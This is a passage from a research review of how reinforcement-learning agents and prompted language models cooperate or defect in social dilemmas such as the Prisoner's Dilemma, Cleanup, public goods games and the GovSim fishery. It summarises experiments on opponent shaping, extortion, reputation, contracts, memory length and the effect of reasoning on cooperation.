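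These agents still maximise a reward, so they are counterexamples to the broader claim that any reward-maximiser will defect. Few people would defend that claim, since a designer can write a reward for almost any behaviour. The reward-sharing experiments in Cleanup also showed that agents can cooperate without fully shared interests. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, divided agents into teams for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Cleanup. They found that a population could earn over 30 per cent more when agents gave some weight to their own or their team's reward than when every agent worked only for the whole population.

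Compte's simulations suggested that people who care only about their own agent's score might still choose such a reward, because a slight bias towards cooperation raised a player's own returns. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a less encouraging result from a Cleanup experiment in which an evolutionary process selected the agents' extra rewards. Altruistic rewards did not evolve when an agent's success depended on its own score alone, but they could evolve when group members succeeded or failed together. Companies that compete on their own agents' results are closer to the condition in which altruism did not evolve.

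### Learning that anticipates learning

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) changed the learning rule but not the reward. Their method, LOLA, was an early form of opponent shaping. Unlike an independent learner, a LOLA agent accounts for how its own policy affects the co-player's next update.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the expected returns. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the slope with respect to θ₁, and ∇₂ for the slope with respect to θ₂. A LOLA agent then does the following:

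1. It predicts the co-player's next update, assuming that the co-player simply climbs its own return: Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.
2. It considers its own return after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂).
3. It works out how a change in θ₁ would alter Δθ₂, and moves θ₁ in the direction that raises the later return.

For small steps, the rule is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ and η are step sizes. Without the last term, this is an ordinary independent learner. The last term multiplies what the agent gains from a change in the co-player's policy by the agent's effect on the direction of that change.

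This term has no effect on learners without memory in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. The co-player's slope there is always −1, as derived earlier, so the agent cannot affect what the co-player learns.

A LOLA agent that remembers the previous round can lead its co-player to learn cooperation. Let m be how much more likely the agent is to cooperate after the co-player has cooperated than after it has defected, so that m = 1 is tit-for-tat. By cooperating, the co-player loses 1 point now but gains 3m points on average in the next round, so its slope becomes −1 + 3γm, where γ is the discount factor. The co-player learns to cooperate if m is above 1/(3γ), which is about 0.35 at the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used. A LOLA agent therefore has a reason to raise m that an independent learner does not take into account.

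Foerster and colleagues trained agents that remembered one round of play on a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. Greed and fear are twice as large in this game as in the standard one, relative to the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost complete defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent.

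They also paired the two kinds of learner with each other. Each cell shows the average payoff per round to the learner named on the left:

| | Against an independent learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns more with LOLA whichever kind of co-player it faces, so a completely selfish designer would choose LOLA over independent learning in this game. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) also concludes that self-interested agents can reach the best joint outcome with an appropriate learning rule. Mutual defection therefore depended on the agents learning independently, since equally selfish agents cooperated when they used LOLA.

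LOLA needs a lot of information to achieve this. The agents in the table could read their co-player's policy and calculate exact slopes. When Foerster and colleagues had the agents estimate the slopes from play, the average for a LOLA pair fell to −1.17. They also tested a grid world called the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent each earn 1 point for any coin they take, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they could read the co-player's policy, but only about 60 per cent when they had to infer it from behaviour. These rates give the pair an average of 0.6 and 0.2 points per coin respectively, out of a possible 1.

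LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempts to shape it. LOLA can also move away from stable outcomes that ordinary learners would keep. Successors such as Advantage Alignment still model the co-player's learning. Another family of methods uses slow learners that observe many updates by fast ones, so someone must assign the two roles in advance.

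### A more varied set of co-players

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without any of these methods. Their agents learned from their own reward and had no access to other agents' policies or learning rules. The payoffs were those of the LOLA experiments with 2 points added to each, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Every episode lasted 100 rounds.

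Each agent was a small recurrent network that read the whole history of the episode so far. Training changed the network's weights only between episodes, but within an episode the network could still adapt its play to what the co-player had done. Researchers call this in-context learning.

An agent played half of its episodes with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to work out which kind of co-player it had from the co-player's moves alone.

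Weis and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, and with both, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. The first, A2C, is a standard method for independent learners and is closely related to the A3C used in the Cleanup and Harvest experiments. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the course of the game, simulates the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher reward.

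Two tests removed the need for agents to work out who their co-player was. In one, agents trained only with other learners. In the other, agents still trained with a mixture of learners and fixed-strategy co-players, but at the start of each episode they received either the co-player's strategy or a signal that it was a learner. Both changes led to mutual defection.

### From adaptation through extortion to cooperation

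The explanation that Weis and colleagues give builds on a mechanism that Alexander Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025. They tested it one step at a time:

1. **Adaptation.** Agents that trained only with random fixed strategies learned to identify a strategy during the episode and switch to the best reply.
2. **Extortion.** Weis and colleagues froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make the adaptive one cooperate on unequal terms.
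3. **Mutual extortion.** They then trained two extorters against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then, as the weights changed, across training.

As an example of extortion, suppose the payoffs are R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0, and an extorter always defects after the co-player defects but cooperates 75 per cent of the time after the co-player cooperates. A co-player that always cooperates then averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per round, while one that always defects soon gets 0. The co-player's best reply is therefore to cooperate, which gives the extorter 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

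Extortion only works on a co-player that adapts, since a permanent defector gives the extorter nothing. The extorters that Weis and colleagues trained with A2C earned about 1.25 per round from their adaptive co-players, apparently with a more complicated strategy than this one. Those trained with the predictive method earned about 0.9.

Two extorters cannot both take the larger share, but each makes cooperation profitable for the other. Since each still adapts to what is profitable, both cooperate more. The two variants failed because an agent that trains only with other learners, or that knows its co-player's type in advance, has little reason to learn to adapt within an episode. Its co-player then cannot extort it, so nothing pushes the pair away from defection. The random strategies keep an agent adapting, because it would otherwise lose reward in half its episodes.

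The last step is less well supported for A2C than for the predictive method. Pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The full mixture was more reliable.

This is the strongest challenge so far to the claim that reward-maximising learners defect by default. Inequity aversion changes agents' rewards, and LOLA changes their learning rule. Here, the A2C agents were selfish independent learners with the same payoffs in every condition, and whether they defected depended on their training partners. Studies in this field usually train a learner against one other learner, but other designs are possible, so anyone who claims that such agents defect by default has to specify which set of training partners is the default.

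The agents cooperated when doing so increased their own reward. Partway through training, they still tried to extort their co-players at the start of an episode, and they defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

The experiment covers only one game, in which two players choose between two actions and see each other's last move perfectly. In a larger group, withholding cooperation would also hurt other cooperators, so extortion may not work in the same way. Weis and colleagues did not test a grid world, where agents would have to learn how to cooperate as well as when. They reported only one mixture, half learners and half random strategies, so it is unclear how much variety is needed. For A2C, they searched for good training settings and reported the best.

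The fixed length of 100 rounds could matter too. Weis and colleagues argue that it is long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last one, which could then lead it to defect in the round before that, and so on.

They suggest that their result could extend to large language models, which already adapt to their context and learn from varied data. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not test it. Varied text also differs from varied partners, who respond to what an agent does.

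### Human groups with and without reputations

Experiments with people can also show whether defection depends on the payoffs or on other features of the situation. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each condition.

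In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour and could see how much everyone had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and each player saw only their own contribution. Both conditions had the same rules and paid half a penny per point.

Groups cleaned and earned significantly more when members were identifiable. They also relied more on taking turns at the river and less on dividing it into territories. Groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Because the same people played both conditions, a lack of skill or understanding cannot explain why they cleaned less when anonymous.

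Their situation was easier than the one that defeats selfish learners in Cleanup. Tutorials had taught them that dirt slows the growth of apples, and each episode began with a clean river and a full orchard. McKee and colleagues sorted players into cooperators and defectors by how long they cleaned, and compared the apples they collected:

| | Average apples per player |
|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 372 |
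| Everyone defects | 110 |
| Lone cooperator among four defectors | 150 |
| Lone defector among four cooperators | 466 |

A free-rider among cooperators did best, so players had an incentive to exploit others (greed). They had no reason to defect out of fear of being exploited, because a lone cooperator still collected more than players did when everyone defected. These comparisons use averages from people who chose for themselves whether to cooperate, so skill may account for part of the differences. The untaught agents in the previous section faced a harder problem, since apples appeared only once three of them cleaned.

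McKee and colleagues also trained artificial agents that reproduced the effect of anonymity, but those agents had an added reward too. It penalised them for cleaning less than the group average and, less heavily, for cleaning more than the average. In the anonymous version, they could track only the contributions of nearby agents. Their cooperation is therefore evidence about agents with a built-in concern for reputation. Hughes and colleagues, whose 2025 paper appears to report the same human experiment, say that other motives could explain people's behaviour, though they knew of no other learning model that reproduced the effect.

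The human result shows that the same people, in the same game and for the same pay, can free-ride or cooperate depending on what they know about one another. It does not show that selfish people cooperate once others can identify them, because the players probably cared about more than money.

Identification had the opposite effect on the agents that Weis and colleagues trained. But these agents learned a co-player's type before play began, so they no longer needed to respond to its behaviour, whereas the people learned who had done what during the game, which gave them more behaviour to respond to.

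## Language models prompted to play simple games

Like the people who played Cleanup, a language model brings habits from outside the game. Its developer first trains a large neural network to continue human-written text, then trains it further to follow instructions and, in many recent models, to reason step by step before answering. To test the model in a game, a researcher writes out the rules in a prompt, asks for a move and records the reply. The points the model wins or loses do not change the network's weights. In a repeated game, the model also reads a record of earlier rounds and may adapt to it, as the small networks of Weis and colleagues did within an episode. Those networks learned how to adapt by earning reward in that game, whereas a language model learned how to adapt from other material.

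Some of the text that language models are trained on discusses these games. A model that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma can reproduce the textbook answer, or the moral people usually draw from the game, without weighing the payoffs in the prompt.

### One-shot games

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own total points. The models played four social dilemmas:

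- a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1;
- a public goods game for three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds;
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it also takes $2 from the other, so it pays to undercut by a dollar until both name $2.

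When the models played each game only once, the recent ones nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80 per cent of cases.

Under standard theory, players should defect in all four games. Defection always pays more in this public goods game and in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other two games, defection follows if each player also assumes that the other will avoid bad options. A model that defects when told to maximise its own points has therefore done the task correctly. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, GPT-4o averaged −0.13, while the other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. The one-shot results show that recent models can identify the selfish move and will choose it when instructed, but they can't show what a model would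 do if cooperation also served its own interests.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues tested that by adding four mechanisms to the same games, again telling each model to maximise its own points.

In the repeated games, two players meet again after each round with probability 0.8 and see what happened in the last three rounds. This probability serves as the discount factor. By the formula derived earlier for grim, cooperation in their Prisoner's Dilemma needs a discount factor of at least 1/2, so 0.8 is well above the minimum.

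In the reputation setting, partners change every round, but each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows what that partner's previous partners had done in earlier rounds. In theory this helps, because players can then tell someone who exploited a cooperator from someone who punished a defector.

Under mediation, players can let a third party, the mediator, choose for them, and they know its rules in advance. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 if the partner also delegates, while defecting would earn 1. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating earns the same as defecting.

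A contract sets payments based on players' actions. For example, if a player who defects against a cooperator must transfer 2 points to the cooperator, the defector ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Each player then earns one point more by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models had to write the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all the models voted, and only the winning proposal was available.

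Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among selfish players in equilibrium, given a high enough chance of further rounds where the game repeats. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The theory therefore doesn't predict that one mechanism will work better than another, but in practice they differed greatly:

| Mechanism | Average score across all models | Score after selection for higher payoffs |
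|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues could not run it for reputation, where partners keep changing.

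The same models that defected in one-shot games often cooperated in other games under an unchanged instruction to maximise their own points. Their most common stated reasons were their own payoff and equilibrium play. This is good evidence that recent models do not always defect when prompted to be selfish.

The models' behaviour under reputation is harder to explain as calculation. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although this should have weakened the incentive to cooperate. Each combination of models and game was run only three times, so the averages over many games are more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

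Contracts also raise a fairness problem that the average does not show. Under contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have if every player had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

### Asking for a whole strategy

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their move in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and after each possible outcome of the previous round. They did this because a record of play shows only how a model responded to the moves its partner actually made. They asked each question 50 times, called the options L and R, and avoided the game's usual wording. They then repeated the experiment with the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" added to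 the prompt.

| Model | Strategy with the neutral prompt | Strategy with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Defects only after being exploited | Almost always defects |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pavlov with some randomness | Almost always defects |
| GPT-4o | Grim | Almost always defects |
| GPT-5 | Between Claude's strategy and Pavlov | Pavlov with some randomness |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Tit-for-tat with some forgiveness | Grim |

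The added sentence hardly changed the task, because the neutral prompt already described the final reward as the total points from all rounds. It also did not make Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o better at earning points. In this game, two players that always defect get 1 point each per round, while two grim players get 3 each. The three models probably took the sentence as a cue to compete, since they reacted in much the same way to "Think about winning."

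The five models also cooperated where selfish players would not. When told in advance that a game would last exactly ten rounds, four models cooperated throughout and GPT-5 defected only in the last round. Claude kept the same strategy when the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 1 to 50 per cent.

Earlier experiments in which models actually played games also had mixed results. Elif Akata and colleagues found in 2025 that language models could cooperate in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas but often became unforgiving after a defection, according to *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

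Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a computer program. The instructions used one of four words for a selfish attitude, such as "opportunistic", or one of four for a collective attitude, such as "altruistic". They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, and tested each program against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds. The figures show how often the programs cooperated, with the collective attitude first:

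| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

Every model cooperated far more under the collective attitude than under the selfish one, though Gemini's collective programs for the public goods game cooperated in well under half of situations. The selfish programs didn't always defect. In the collective-risk game, each player gets a benefit worth twice the cost of contributing if at least half the group contributes. A selfish player therefore gains by contributing when its contribution is the one that reaches the threshold.

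### Other effects of wording

Small details in a prompt can also affect cooperation. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) paired different models in a public goods game and falsely told some of them that they were playing against themselves. Each model could contribute up to 10 points per round. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, Qwen3 contributed 2.8 points less if told it was playing against itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to be selfish and its partner to put collective welfare first, Claude contributed 3.9 points more if told the same.

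Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasoning before each move. Nearly all the differences fell below one point. The first result may therefore have depended on the reminders, which Claude sometimes mentioned in its reasoning, rather than on a stable attitude towards copies of itself.

A game's moral setting may also affect how models play. Steffen Backmann and colleagues built MoralSim, which presents the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game as decisions such as whether to help fund protections for users. According to Long and Teplica's summary, none of the models consistently made the moral choice when it conflicted with the incentives. GPT-4o-mini made it most often and Qwen3-235B least often.

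Familiarity with a game could also matter, but these studies do not measure its effect. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or appears so often in training text. Neutral names for the options would not completely disguise the game, because a model could recognise it from the payoffs alone. Pal and colleagues, for example, used 3, 0, 5 and 1 in their first experiment, the standard payoffs in the research literature. A better test would compare familiar and unfamiliar descriptions of games with the same incentives.

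### Longer records of past play

A longer record of earlier moves does not always help a language model cooperate. Liu and colleagues tested seven open models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. Groups of two or three copies of the same model played up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round. The researchers prompted the models to pursue long-term cumulative reward and showed them between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds.

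Without a record, the models mostly defected. A short record raised cooperation sharply, but in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the record grew longer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds with a two-round record but in only 21 per cent with an 80-round record. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51 to 10 per cent, and its reward fell by about 40 per cent. These models therefore did worse at the task the prompt set them.

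In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at or above 95 per cent at every record length of two rounds or more, so a long record alone is not enough to cause a collapse. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated steadily in several games, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to lasting records of retaliation. An occasional defection provokes another, and both remain in the prompt for up to 80 rounds. To test whether prompt length alone caused the decline, they kept the prompts equally long but replaced the real record with an invented one full of cooperation. The models then cooperated much more. A short memory evidently stops some of these models from retaliating, since they can no longer see the defections that provoked them.

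The models' written reasoning also changed, with more language about the future in combinations that kept cooperating. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of this forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, and its cooperation rate with an 80-round record rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught the model to cooperate as well as to think ahead, although simple copying is less likely because cooperation also rose in games with different options.

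In *CoopEval*, changing the record between two and four rounds had little effect on the results for repetition. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the collapse usually came with records longer than four rounds.

### Does reasoning cause defection?

The best-known evidence of defection comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. With all seven in one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it gave.

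In every round, the models could also choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or use to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took 3 away. Members had to give up tokens they could have kept to sanction others, so enforcement was a second dilemma, like the fines in Harvest.

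| Model | Mean contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The first four are conventional models and the rest are reasoning models. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. Those people enforced cooperation mostly through punishment, whereas every model used rewards more than punishment.

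The prompts gave no goal, so these results don't simply reflect an instruction to be selfish. In its explanations, o1-mini often justified contributing nothing on the grounds that this maximised its own payoff, an objective it had apparently adopted without being told to.

But the models also differed in size, training data and developer, so their average scores don't show the effect of reasoning alone. The three reasoning settings of o3-mini are a closer comparison, and the mean contribution rose with the amount of reasoning. The highest setting was less successful than its mean suggests, since many of the contributions were very small and the copies earned 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have kept if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at that setting and one of o1-preview, so both results are tentative.

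More recent comparisons are less clear-cut. In *CoopEval*, both versions of Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games and did about equally well under mediation. The small Qwen model, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. However, Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, the comparison would not completely isolate the effect of reasoning.

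Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, studied small open models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The reasoning models tended to choose the immediate payoff over long-term cooperation. When reminded in the prompt to maximise their total payoff over all rounds, several began to reciprocate. The conventional models were more cooperative but often failed to retaliate, which left them open to exploitation.

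Liu and colleagues offer stronger evidence that reasoning itself can harm cooperation, because they compared the same models with and without it. Cooperation generally declined more slowly as the record of play grew when they stopped models from reasoning before each move, even though they had prompted the models to seek long-term reward.

Reasoning seems to make a model more likely to act on whatever objective and time horizon it has adopted. This explains the results better than the view that reasoning only makes models better at the task as worded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts stated no goal, and some of Liu and colleagues' models earned less because their reasoning led them into lasting retaliation. In a one-shot dilemma, acting on a selfish objective leads to defection. In a repeated game, or one with contracts, the same objective can lead to cooperation if the model takes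 the later payoffs into account, which some models do reliably and others do only when reminded.

### Contributions that help nobody

High cooperation can also come from a habit that has little to do with the game. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), using a six-player collective-risk game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. The group's target is 120 units, or 20 per player if shared equally. If the group falls short, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

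If players care only about their average payoff, the group does best by contributing just enough to reach the target when the risk p is above one half, and nothing when p is below one half. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per copy at every p above zero. Four of the five also contributed when p was zero, which concern for the group cannot explain, because those contributions lost them units and benefited nobody.

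The original prompt said the game was about climate change, said the group "must" reach the target and never stated a player's goal. Huynh and colleagues replaced the moral language with neutral wording, but most models still contributed at zero risk. They then told the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered, which had a much larger effect. The table gives contributions at zero risk under the original prompt and the one that stated this goal.

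| Model | Original prompt | Neutral prompt with selfish goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Even with the stated goal, Claude and Gemini returned to contributing about 20 units when the risk was only 10 per cent. Strong risk aversion could explain this. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to move from a low contribution at low risk (7.7 units) to an equal share at high risk (20.1 units).

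Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners. The group cannot reach the target if all five always contribute nothing, and it reaches the target without the model's help if all five always contribute 4. In both cases the best response is to contribute nothing, but no model consistently did so. Average contributions across the two cases ranged from 4.5 units for GPT-5.6 Luna to about 33 for Grok, both with partners who always contributed 4.

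Some of this waste is understandable, because the models did not know that their partners followed fixed rules, and an early contribution could be a reasonable way to test how those partners would respond. The scripted games also used the original prompt, which stated no goal. Contributions made after the outcome was certain are better evidence of a fixed habit. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna made almost none, while Qwen3 contributed another 8 to 12 units and Grok another 11 to 16. Even some of these contributions may be the models' arithmetic errors, because the prompt did not show the running total.

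When Huynh and colleagues asked directly which of two strategies had the higher payoff at a given risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, but the models' contributions in the game barely changed with the risk. A model's ability to identify the better strategy when asked is therefore weak evidence about how it will play, and a record of cooperation is equally weak evidence that it responds to incentives.

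### Selection by payoff

These studies come closest to learning from payoffs when they simulate selection among models, with users copying whichever choice earned more. In *CoopEval*, selection lowered the average score when there was no mechanism. With repetition, it brought the population close to universal cooperation, because models that cooperated well with one another replaced those that did not.

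Group size also affected the result. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who could copy another user's choice of model and attitude. In groups of 64, selfish attitudes took over and welfare reached 4 to 23 per cent of its possible range, depending on the game. In groups of four, it reached 57 to 91 per cent. A small group may by chance contain only collective programs, and other users then copy its members because their payoffs are high.

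In Huynh and colleagues' own simulation, selection in a population of six favoured Qwen3, which contributed the least relative to its partners. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed an equal share. The larger population helped the cooperative model, but this does not conflict with the result for larger groups, because group size stayed the same.

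Selection of this kind can only choose among behaviours that the models already have, whereas a reward-maximising learner can discover new ones through its rewards. A prompted model may defect because it has correctly followed a selfish instruction, or cooperate because it tends to contribute an equal share. Neither result confirms or refutes a claim about reward-maximising learners, since the same network might behave quite differently after thousands of rounds of training on its own payoff. Its initial habits could still affect what it learns, as starting values did for Q-learners that rarely explored.

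## Language models in shared-resource environments

In a matrix game, a prompted model can cooperate by writing one word, but sustaining a shared fishery or orchard takes a long series of good decisions. Failure can therefore result from poor decisions rather than an attempt to exploit others. Several research groups have tested language models in these shared-resource dilemmas, again without changing the models' weights.

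### Fishing and talking

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model fish the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The group can therefore take half the stock each month without shrinking it. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month this way, or 120 tons over the 12-month game. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each.

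GPT-4o did best of the models tested in 2024, with the resource lasting all 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs. Those runs included two other settings with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. Seven of the 13 models in the main comparison usually exhausted the resource in the first month.

Selfishness is a poor explanation for such an early collapse. If four agents take 10 tons each, the fifth can take the remaining 60 and end the game, but it would get 120 by taking 10 tons a month for 12 months. An agent gains from emptying the lake at once only if it expects the others to do the same.

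Miscalculation explains more of the overuse. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch with no group involved, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Accuracy on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation between models in how long the resource lasted. More capable models do better at most tasks, so the correlation alone does not establish a cause, but one experiment supports the same explanation. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the sustainable limit and warned that stocks would fall if everyone exceeded it. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. They present this as moral reasoning, in which an agent asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also supplied the number the models had trouble calculating, and it left the payoffs unchanged.

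When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. The more successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent more without discussion.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a later version of GovSim in which the agents write their own rules and vote on them, and the simulation enforces the result. This raised the survival rate of whole communities by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when the harvest could not support all five agents.

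### A river and an orchard with hidden rules

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SocialJax by an overlapping team, is the closest match to the grid-world experiments. Its two games, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest, keep the basic dilemmas of Cleanup and Harvest but change the map and some of the rules between episodes.

In OpenCleanup, an agent needs the right tool to remove waste. It makes a tool by picking up two of four basic parts in order, and only 7 of the 16 possible pairs do anything. Dark waste has to become medium and then light before an agent can clear it, and each step takes a different tool. In OpenHarvest, apples ripen and eventually rot, and their value depends on colour and ripeness. The agents have to discover which tools work and how much the apples are worth.

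The prompts define each agent's success by its own apples or points. Under the heading "YOUR OBJECTIVE", the OpenCleanup prompt states, "Only the apples YOU eat count for you", and adds that cleaning helps everyone while apples go to whoever gets there first. The OpenHarvest prompt includes the line "Only the points YOU earn count for you." Neither prompt tells the agent to ignore the others' welfare, but an agent that leaves the cleaning to others is still pursuing its assigned objective. The OpenHarvest prompt also states that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial, so the models had been told about the consequences of overpicking.

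Guo and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played three episodes of each game. Each episode had five trials of up to 400 steps, all on the same map with the same hidden rules.

The agents could not communicate or see one another's scores. At every step, each agent received a text map of its surroundings, a record of what its actions had done, a list of what it had seen others do, and its notes. It then chose an action and could make one change to the notes. After each trial, it condensed the notes into a short list of lessons, which it could read in the next trial.

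Guo and colleagues checked that the games were dilemmas by instructing some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents earned more regardless of how many co-players cared about the group, so both greed and fear were present. OpenCleanup, like Chicken, had greed but no fear. Apples grow only if somebody cleans, so a lone cooperator earned more than agents did when all five were selfish.

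### How agents left the cleaning to others

Agents spent much of the first trial of OpenCleanup testing tools. Almost every model scored higher in the second trial, but for several models the gain did not last.

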